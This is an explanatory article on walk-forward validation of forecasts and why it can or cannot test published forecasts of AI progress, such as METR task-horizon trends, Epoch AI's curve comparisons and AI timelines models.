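# Walk-forward validation and AI forecasts that cannot yet be checked

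## What is walk-forward validation, and what does it need?

Walk-forward validation tests a forecasting method on past data. The tester hides the later part of the data, fits the method to the earlier part, and scores its forecast against the hidden values, then moves the forecast's starting date forward and repeats the process. Retailers, economists and traders use it on sales, interest rates and share prices, and researchers have begun to use it on measures of AI progress.

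Walk-forward validation needs past outcomes for the forecast's central object, the quantity or event that the forecast is mainly about. For example, a forecast might predict the score that the best AI system will reach in six months on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test problems. Benchmark scores go back several years, so a tester can use the same method to forecast six months ahead from many past dates, using only the data available at each date, and measure how far off each forecast was. A tester can't do this for a forecast of the year in which AI systems will do all AI research without human help, because that has never happened and the record contains no outcome to check against.

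### The procedure on eight numbers

Suppose a benchmark's top scores, recorded every six months, are 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 24, 30 and 36. The method under test is a simple one that predicts the next score by adding the average step between successive scores to the latest score.

The tester picks an origin, the date from which the method forecasts, and may use only information available by then. Suppose the first origin is the date of the third score, and the scores so far are 10, 12 and 14. The average step is 2, so the forecast for the fourth score is 16, which is exactly right. The tester then moves the origin to the fourth score, refits the method with the extra value, forecasts the fifth, and repeats this until the record ends. The time from the origin to the target date is the lead time, which is six months here.

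| Origin | Next score | Forecast, expanding window | Forecast, sliding window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd score | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4th score | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5th score | 24 | 20 | 20 |
| 6th score | 30 | 26.8 | 28 |
| 7th score | 36 | 33.3 | 36 |

An expanding window keeps every score since the start, while a sliding window keeps only the latest few, in this case three. After the fifth score, the increase from one score to the next jumps from 2 to 6. Nothing in the earlier data signals this break, so both windows miss it by 4. The sliding window then drops the slow years and is exactly right again two origins later, while the expanding window still includes them in its average. Over the five origins, the sliding window misses by 1.2 on average and the expanding window by about 2. On a noisy series with no break, the expanding window would probably do better, because averaging only three scores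 removes little of the noise. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) reports that most practitioners prefer the expanding window, especially for short series, where they need all the history.

An average error is hard to interpret without a benchmark. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) recommends the naive forecast, which assumes that the next value will equal the last one. Its average error here is 4.4, which is higher than that of either version of the method. On a pure random walk, no method is truly better than the naive forecast, and any that appears to be has been lucky.

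Forecasting researchers mostly call walk-forward validation "rolling-origin evaluation", and *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026) treats the two terms as synonyms. Armstrong and Grohman gave an early example in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972). Starting from 1962, they forecast American air travel for each year from 1963 to 1968, then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast the remaining years again, and so on. Their econometric model had an average error of 5.8%, compared with 19.3% for a constant growth rate recalculated each time from the latest ten years and 28.1% for forecasts by the Federal Aviation Administration's experts. Tashman (2000) later reviewed the design of out-of-sample tests, which score a method on data not used to fit it, and recommended rolling origins, refitting at each origin, and more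 than one test period. LuxAlgo's *Walk-forward analysis* notes that people in finance usually credit Robert Pardo's 1992 book on trading systems.

### How it differs from other checks

In-sample fit measures how closely a curve follows the data it was fitted to. A polynomial with eight coefficients passes exactly through all eight scores above. When extended by one step, it gives a ninth score of 122.

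Ordinary cross-validation holds data back at random, so the method often sees values from both before and after the gap. If the sixth score, 24, is hidden, the midpoint of its neighbours, 18 and 30, matches it exactly. A forecaster who had only the first five scores missed by 4. Filling a gap is a different task from forecasting, and a trend break reduces its accuracy much less. However, Hewamalage and colleagues report that random splitting is sound for purely autoregressive models (those that predict a series only from its own recent values), provided that the model has captured the dependence between successive values.

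A hindcast runs a present-day model from an earlier starting point. For example, someone might start a simulation built in 2026 from the conditions of 2020 and compare its output with what happened next. A hindcast resembles walk-forward validation but is a weaker test, because the people who chose the equations, and often the parameter values, knew what happened after 2020.

To make a frozen forecast, the forecaster publishes it with a date and a scoring rule before the outcome is known, and doesn't change it afterward. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, published predictions on 14 January 2026 about AI progress that year. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) revisits them ten months before they were due and concludes that those on software engineering already looked much too conservative. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls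 in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this way of testing the gold standard. Its drawback is that the forecast can't be scored until the full lead time has passed.

### Leakage

In walk-forward validation, a forecast must not use information from after the origin. Using such information, usually by accident, is called leakage. Some leakage comes from mishandling data. For example, an analyst who smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it lets later values alter earlier ones. Nguyen (2026), in *corrscore*, describes a test of correlation forecasts in which the "realized" outcome came from data ending near the origin, when it should have started strictly after it. The overlap made a naive forecast look decisively better than a real model, and the corrected test showed the opposite. Revised data can also cause leakage, which is harder to notice. Paleka and colleagues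 note that in 2002 Enron restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer hold the figures an investor would have seen at the time.

A subtler leak comes from the analyst's own knowledge of later events. The software may see only data up to 2023, but the person who chose which curves to try has lived through 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an expanding-window comparison of growth curves, includes a candidate with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Nobody at its earliest forecast origin, January 2024, would have thought to separate them. That is not a fault in a study of whether progress had sped up, but it means that a good score for that curve is not evidence that someone in January 2024 could have forecast as well. Armstrong and Grohman acknowledged a version of this problem in a footnote, saying that the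 events had already occurred but that they did not expect serious contamination because they were not experts on air travel.

Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018) are stricter in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*. They write that researchers "have lived through the hold-out sample", so the only true out-of-sample test is live trading. They also rule out working out why a model failed on the hidden data, repairing it and running it on the same data again, because the second run is no longer a real test. And if researchers try enough strategies, even a meaningless one can pass. Their example is a strategy that buys shares whose ticker symbol has S as its third letter and bets against those with U in that position. It did well on New York stocks from 1963 to 1988 and even better from 1989 to 2015.

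Language models have the same problem when they make forecasts, since their training text may describe the outcome. The obvious check is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) applied a check of this kind to five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff. Four of the five failed, even though leakage was impossible. A model legitimately knows more about times close to its cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that no one can distinguish this knowledge from leakage using forecasts and outcomes alone. They also show that if leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the truth, the squared error falls by a share of *w*(2 − *w*). Moving halfway removes 75% of the error, and moving three-tenths of the way removes 51%. The same formula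 applies to a human analyst whose hindsight pulls a forecast toward the truth.

### The AI forecasts in question

Trend extrapolations extend a measured series. The best known uses METR's task horizon, the human working time of tasks that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks, ran AI systems on the same tasks, and fitted each system's chance of success as

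*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

where *t* is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The chance of success is therefore 50% when *t* equals *h*, and *h* is the 50% task horizon. For systems released from 2019 to early 2025 it doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. The central object of the extrapolation is the date on which the task horizon passes one month of work, or 167 hours, which Kwa and colleagues put between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale; a forecast that extends it has the index's future value as its central object.

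Structural models derive the outcome from assumed causes. Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used brains and evolution as yardsticks to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system. Its main result is the year in which someone could afford that much computation. The AI Futures Model simulates how AI speeds up further AI progress as it does more of the coding and research. Its main result is the date at which coding is fully automated, and later milestones follow from that date. GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economy, links investment, computation and the automation of work in a feedback loop. Its main result is the path of economic output as automation spreads. Epoch AI describes GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as its own forecasts.

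A scenario describes one possible future as a series of dated events. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe the arrival of superhuman AI, with predictive accuracy as their stated goal. When they published it, 2027 was their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

Expert surveys collect judgments instead of using a model. The research group AI Impacts has run surveys asking AI researchers when unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year is the main quantity the surveys forecast.

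### What the test needs

Walk-forward validation needs repeated observations of a quantity, a stable way of measuring it, known outcomes at the lead time of interest, and enough separate windows.

Walk-forward validation needs a quantity that is observed repeatedly, so that the tester can fit the method to values from before the origin and score it on later ones. The task horizon qualifies because it gets a new value whenever METR measures another system. The first full automation of AI research would not qualify even after it happened, because a single event gives one outcome to score and no earlier ones to fit the method to.

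Measurement is stable when a change in the numbers reflects a change in the world. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a new set of tasks and new software for running them, but it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had older values. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the software through which models use tools. The new values mostly fell within the old margins of error, so the inconsistency in this case looks small, but a tester still has to choose which set of values to forecast from.

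A question resolves when someone knows the outcome well enough to score a forecast against it. Walk-forward validation needs questions that have resolved at the lead time that matters. Success at short lead times is a poor substitute for a test at long ones because, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, a forecast one step ahead and a forecast 400 steps ahead may depend on quite different features of a series. Questions about whether something will happen by a distant date can also give away their answers. If a tester in December 2026 gathers questions from 2023 that have already resolved, and one of them is "Will AI systems do all AI research by 2035?", the answer must be yes, since a no could not be known until 2035. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, could be answered without forecasting for reasons like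 this. They would include only questions for which the tester can already check every possible answer.

A walk-forward test can have far fewer separate windows than forecasts. Armstrong and Grohman had 21 forecasts for each method, but six were at a lead of one year and only one at six years, and all 21 covered the same six years of air travel. In the toy series, a single trend break spoils three of the five expanding-window forecasts, so the three misses count as only one piece of evidence. Nguyen warns that an ordinary significance test on such linked scores overstates how certain the result is. Armstrong and Grohman's test probably did so, because it treated the 21 forecasts as separate pairs. Longer lead times leave room for even fewer separate windows. A seven-year record, with two years set aside for the first fit, has room for five one-year windows that do not overlap, two two-year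 windows, or one five-year window.

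## What has the test shown where it can be run on AI trends?

Researchers have run walk-forward tests, or similar tests, on benchmark scores, on indices that combine benchmarks, and on METR's task horizon. Most of these tests cover forecasts made a few months ahead, and none goes much beyond a year. Over these periods, simple trend lines predict fairly well while a trend lasts but badly when it changes.

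### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Epoch AI ran the most complete of these tests in April 2026 to find out whether AI progress had sped up. It fitted a straight line and an upward-bending curve to the early data, then compared how well each predicted the later scores. If progress is speeding up, the curve should predict them better.

The contest used four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the natural logarithm of METR's 50% task horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. To build the mathematics index, Epoch AI modelled the chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly as

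σ(*a*ⱼ(θᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ sets how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function. This puts models that took different tests on one scale. It also lets in a small leak. Unless the analyst re-estimates the index at every origin, which Epoch AI does not describe doing, later models help to set the difficulty of the questions and so the scores of earlier models.

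Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with *t* as the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or a line with one break | Constant, or a single change of rate |
| Log-augmented | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up very slowly |
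| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Speeds up at a pace set by *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Speeds up in proportion to its own growth |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Reaches infinity at *t*₀ |

Because the task horizon is on a log scale, a straight line means exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. If *c* is above zero, the last five curves all bend upward from that line, so they describe superexponential growth in the task horizon.

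Epoch AI used an expanding window that began with just enough data to give each curve four or five points and grew by one observation at a time. It scored the forecasts by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which weights large misses heavily. It calculated this error at five lead times: the next observation only, and all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. Before seeing the results, it chose six months as the main lead time, as a compromise between forecasting a meaningful distance ahead and working with a short record.

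| Measure | Earliest training cutoff | Six-month windows without overlap, at most | Faster than a straight line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log task horizon | January 2024 | 4 | Yes |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | 3 | Yes |
| WeirdML index | January 2025 | 2 | No |

The third column follows from the cutoffs and the study's date. At a lead time of 12 months, there is room for two separate windows for the task horizon and one for each of the other measures.

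Epoch AI also prepared each dataset in four ways, because the choice of which models to count can create a trend. One version kept only models that set a new record. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, and one of them interpolated between records so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress. The broad conclusions held in all four versions.

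Epoch AI then checked the ranking's stability by dropping one observation at a time, or a continuous tenth of the record in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns joined a set of "best-performing" fits. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test. It will reveal a ranking that depends on one unusual model, but not one that depends on a single historical event, because dropping one model leaves the event in the record.

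Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had sped up compared with a single straight line fitted from 2023 onward. The reasoning split forecast best across those three. In it, reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several of the other upward-bending curves also forecast well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

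On WeirdML, the single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the benchmark's tight limits on attempts and tools are unlike anything developers had recently trained for. It also notes that the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to detect a break there. The second explanation seems stronger to me, though both could be true.

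The mathematics index and the task horizon are also based on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct results) works best. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### The winning curve and hindsight

The reasoning split relies on hindsight at the earliest origins. OpenAI released the first widely known reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. The windows for the task horizon and the ECI start before that, when there were no data points for fitting the second line.

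A less obvious problem affects the later origins. To forecast a score six months ahead with two lines, a forecaster has to know which line the future model will belong to. By early 2025, it was sensible to guess that the next record would come from a reasoning model. But the test takes the label from the model itself after its release, so the curve uses information that a real forecaster would have had to predict.

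The result therefore supports a narrower claim than an out-of-sample win usually would. It is good evidence that the later models lie on a higher and steeper line. It is also some evidence that, once a new kind of model has appeared, extending a line fitted only to that kind predicts better than extending one fitted to all models.

A stricter comparison would include a curve at a given forecast origin only if someone could have proposed it by then. The piecewise line comes closest to meeting this standard, because it can be fitted without identifying what changed. But it can't locate a break until there are some observations after it, so it mispredicts the observations that arrive in the meantime.

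### An earlier backtest, with dated forecasts

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways to forecast the best score on a benchmark. Each starts from either a model's release date or the computation used to train it, and predicts the score in one of three ways. The first fits an S-shaped curve directly from the starting variable to the score. The other two first predict a general measure of ability, using a straight line fitted to the leading models, and then predict the score from that measure, using an S-shaped curve fitted to all models. One measure is PC-1, the single component that accounts for most of the variation in scores across benchmarks. The other is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

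The backtest covered 38 models and six benchmarks, mostly of question answering, mathematics and instruction following. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They then used an expanding window, adding one group at a time and testing on the next. These are the errors for the leading models, in percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
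|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than training computation on both indirect routes, although it measures nothing about a model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date reflects the combined effect of better algorithms and growing computation. The differences between the methods rest on very few leading models, and the comparison includes no naive forecast, so the table ranks the methods without showing how much skill any of them has.

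For their forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, the second-best method, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. The backtest had used ordinary benchmarks, but the forecasts were for agents, which are systems that use tools over many steps. The forecasts also extended almost a year ahead, although some of the test windows had lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods.

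Pimpale and colleagues gave two forecasts for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The low one, 54%, was for models using a simple agent program that the team wrote, with a cap of 50 messages. The high one, 87%, was for the best agent programs anyone had built. Scores depend heavily on the program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple one and 62.2% with the best public one. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%.

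Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is about six points below the high forecast for January, a smaller miss than the method's typical error in the backtest. The low forecast, which was for a bare agent program, missed by more. By the end of 2025, a similarly bare program from the benchmark's maintainers was scoring above 70%, probably because developers had begun training their models to work as agents, so an elaborate program added less. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that this forecast could be too low, since nearly all their data predated reasoning models.

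The two results also show why a frozen forecast needs a scoring rule. The score for "state-of-the-art" agents could be a developer's own figure, a public leaderboard entry, or the result of a run with many attempts per problem, and these differ by several points.

### The task-horizon trend, checked on later models

In *The Customer Is the Builder*, Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026) asked whether coding agents will lead companies to build software they now buy. To check the trend in METR's task horizon, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% task horizon for leading models released in 2023 and 2024. They then extended the line and compared it with the eight leading models measured later, the last from April 2026.

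All eight lay above the trend line. The median ratio of measured to forecast task horizon was 3.6, or nearly two doublings. A forecaster who trusted the trend at the end of 2024 would have correctly predicted that task horizons would grow, but substantially underestimated how fast.

This is a single-origin test, not a full walk-forward one. The eight misses all come from the same line, so they count as only one observation that the line was too shallow. Malo and colleagues also chose a dividing date just before coding agents arrived in February 2025, knowing that something had changed around then. They say the check "cannot validate the future path" or show that progress will keep speeding up.

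Their own extrapolations depend heavily on the starting year. A line fitted from 2023 has the task horizon doubling about every 129 days and passing one month of work around September 2027, with an interval from April 2027 to February 2028. A line fitted from 2019 reaches one month in November 2028. That date is well outside the first line's interval, which was calculated by resampling the models while keeping the starting year fixed. The whole interval also falls before the range that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025 for the same threshold, though METR has since revised its task set, which may account for a little of the difference.

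### The change of pace in 2024

Other data show a pattern similar to the miss that Malo and colleagues found. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's task horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

If progress continues at 1.9 times the old rate, a straight line fitted before the break forecasts 1/1.9, or 53%, of the gain that follows. For the task horizon, measured in logarithms, the share is 1/1.4, or 71%. These shares are the same at every lead time, but the absolute error grows with lead time, so a forecast 12 months past the break is off by twice as much as one at six months. The line still beats the naive forecast of no gain, so a test that only compares the two would not reveal the problem.

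The two dates are six months apart, and the earlier one is before the release of o1-preview, so the records alone can't establish that reasoning models caused the break. They don't rule it out either, because estimates of a break's date are imprecise when a series gets a new record only every few months.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions), a page of comments by a pseudonymous writer, offers a different reading. It attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI, whose models began to improve about twice as fast, overtook everyone else's, and so became the ones setting the records. Anthropic's models did not speed up in this way in 2024, but their pace similarly doubled in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the leading edge speeding up twice.

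If that is right, forecasting a series of record scores as though it had a single cause is a poor approach, because the slope depends on which company is ahead. A forecaster would need to predict changes of leader as well as each company's rate of improvement. But the data for a single company are sparse, so testing each company separately would leave even fewer windows than Epoch AI had.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

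A larger break appeared in November 2026, when Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next piece of text, so lower is better.

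In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same hidden sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines joined at a break, which fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

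Going by the two fitted lines alone, a forecaster who extended the first line from February 2026 would have predicted a fall of 0.011 over the next six months, against an actual fall of 0.078. The forecast would have captured only 14% of the change, hardly better than assuming no change. Yet for more than three years before that, a forecast of no change would have missed the fitted trend by only about 0.011 at a lead of six months, so nearly any cautious method would have passed the test.

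Refitting one straight line to the whole record adjusts the forecast slowly after a break in the trend. If the models had come out at even intervals, and a fraction *u* of the record lay after the break, the refitted slope would reflect a share *u*²(3 − 2*u*) of the change in slope. Nine months after the break, *u* is a bit under a fifth, so the share is less than a tenth, and the new line would still imply a fall of only about 0.03 a year. A sliding window would adapt much faster.

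*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives two reasons for caution about the break. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into pieces between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the scores, and it admits that the hidden sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the break is a measurement artefact, but he doubts this himself. The factor of seven also depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is roughly four to ten, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

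The cause of the steep stretch matters more for forecasting. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the company is catching up, and the trend should flatten when the backlog is gone. If AI systems are instead speeding up the research, the trend could stay this steep or get steeper. Nine months of data fit both explanations. A trend break, strictly defined, is a lasting change, and it is too early to be sure that this is one.

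The measures of capability did not move with the loss. Techkoll reports that METR finds no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. Earlier, capability had risen without a matching change in the loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that pretraining loss does not reflect, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A forecaster watching the loss would therefore have missed the speed-up of 2024, and one watching the capability indices would have missed whatever happened in early 2026.

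METR has had to rely on such extrapolations. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, based partly on an "aggressive extrapolation" of the task horizon over the next six months. It added that it could not rule out a trend break from an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computation. The break in OpenAI's pretraining loss came about three months later.

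## Why can the test not be run on some published forecasts?

METR's extrapolation for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered six months, and the record already contained several earlier six-month periods on which anyone could test the same method. Many published forecasts can't be tested this way. The record may be too short for the forecast's lead time, or the event may never have happened before. Some models contain a parameter that has no effect until AI passes a milestone, and some forecasts describe outcomes too vaguely for anyone to tell whether they have happened. The difference matters because waiting will fix a short record but not a vague question.

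### Too few windows

Suppose a record covers *T* periods, a method needs at least *m* of them for its first fit, and the lead time is *h*. The earliest origin is the end of period *m*, and the latest is the end of period *T* − *h*, because the outcome has to fall within the record. That leaves

*T* − *m* − *h* + 1

origins, or none if the result is below one. Most of their windows overlap. The number that fit end to end is only (*T* − *m*)/*h*, rounded down.

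For example, the earliest training cutoff in Epoch AI's contest between curves was January 2024, 27 months before the April 2026 study. If a tester could forecast from every month in that span, the totals would be as follows.

| Lead time | Monthly origins | Windows without overlap | Equivalent independent forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 16 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 24 months | 4 | 1 | 1.1 |
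| 36 months | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the number of independent forecasts that would give an equally precise estimate of the method's average error. It assumes that each month brings one new surprise, unrelated to the others and of the same typical size, and that a forecast's error is the sum of the surprises during its lead time. Two 12-month forecasts made a month apart then share 11 of their 12 surprises, so their errors have a correlation of 11/12. For forecasts with a lead time of *h* months made *k* months apart, the correlation is 1 − *k*/*h*, which reaches zero when *k* = *h*. As a result, 16 overlapping forecasts give a less precise estimate than two independent ones.

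Measuring more often barely helps. Weekly scores would give about four times as many origins as monthly scores, but the same few events would determine how all the forecasts turned out. A tester can get more separate windows only by waiting. Four separate three-year windows starting in January 2024 will not be complete until January 2036.

Forecasting specialists recognised the difficulty before most of the current forecasts existed. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked experts which questions the field should work on, and 12 of them rated the resulting list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One question, how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be, scored 4.10 for importance but 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest on the list. Another, how best to validate forecasts using historical data or near-term progress, got the highest importance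 score, 4.62, and an above-average 3.84 for feasibility.

So the experts thought checking forecasts was practical, but finding out how well long-term forecasting works was not. Only eight or nine people rated each question, so small differences between scores mean little, but the gap between 3.84 and 2.13 is large. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count anything beyond five years as long-term. They leave open whether near-term progress can validate such a forecast before it resolves.

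### Events that have never happened

A longer record would not help with an event that has never happened, such as the full automation of AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), states that nobody has a track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (AGI) because it is a one-time event that has not occurred. The review defines AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Older predictions are a poor substitute for a track record because most were informal and had vague targets. The review cites an analysis of 95 of them by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from forecasts that had already failed.

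Some first-time events can still be partly tested. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the trend. They correctly predicted that a program would surpass Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kasparov's rating was the level a program had to reach. No program had ever beaten a world champion in a match, but a tester in 1995 could have learned a good deal about the forecast by running a walk-forward test on the three decades of ratings.

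Forecasts of automated coding have a trend to extrapolate but no clear threshold at which it reaches automated coding. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Model, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model estimated the date from METR's task horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) lists a "huge" weakness of this approach: it is unclear what task horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

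The forecast date depends on the choice of threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required 80% task horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also put the current doubling time at four months. At that pace, the lower threshold would be reached log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings sooner, which is a little over six months. Even a perfect walk-forward score for the task-horizon trend would not show which threshold was right.

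By August the group preferred a different series, the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers at AI companies. The group extrapolates the speed-up minus one until it reaches the level expected of an Automated Coder. This may well be a better indicator, since it is closer to what is being forecast, but the forecasters still have to choose that level by judgment.

### Parameters that have not yet acted

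Some models include a cause that has had little or no effect so far. The most important example is feedback from automated research, in which AI speeds up AI progress, which produces better AI, and so on. A toy formula shows why past data can't measure it. Let the rate of progress be

*r* = 1 + *ka*,

where 1 is the historical rate, *a* is the share of AI research that AI systems do, and *k* is the strength of the feedback. While *a* is zero, *r* equals 1 whatever *k* is. Every value of *k* gives the same forecasts at every past origin and gets the same walk-forward score. When *a* reaches 5%, values of 1 and 4 for *k* give rates of 1.05 and 1.20, a difference that a short and noisy record can easily hide. At full automation they give rates of 2 and 5.

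A model with such a parameter can therefore do well in a walk-forward test for reasons unrelated to its most important assumption. Sarma and colleagues describe three camps on what happens once AI reaches human level at key tasks. One expects fast but continuous improvement over years, another expects years of progress within months or weeks, and the third expects bottlenecks to hold progress back for a decade or more. All three views can fit the same record up to that point, so a test on that record can't show which is right.

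Yet the published dates depend heavily on assumptions about this feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. A significant part of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

Some evidence about the feedback arrived in November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, from which Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In their own forecasts, made less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up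 that large by November was below 4% even in the most aggressive version of the model.

That was a real test of a frozen forecast, and the model did badly. But the evidence was an estimate multiplied by a guess. Applying the 80% to METR's whole range gives a speed-up from about 1.2 to 2.5. Even an exact figure of 1.7 would leave the strength of the feedback uncertain, because in the toy formula it fixes only the product *ka*, at 0.7. AI could be doing a fifth of the research with a *k* of 3.5, or seven-tenths of it with a *k* of 1. At full automation, progress would be 4.5 times as fast as the historical rate in the first case and twice as fast in the second.

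Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 figure. In those futures, the median date for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" was February 2027. They define this milestone as roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, made the dates later. Filtering the futures this way is a sensible use of new data, but the same data can't then test the model's predictions, because the results were selected to match them. The group could not reach a strong conclusion about which of its assumptions had failed.

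Sarma and colleagues judge that the most informative data on how much AI contributes to AI research, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes, belong to the AI companies. They also warn that faster inputs to research do not guarantee faster results, since more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

### Outcomes too vague to resolve

Some forecasts cannot be tested because no one could settle whether the predicted event had happened. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. They accept that a definition requiring *every* task is coherent, but under looser definitions two careful judges could disagree about the same system.

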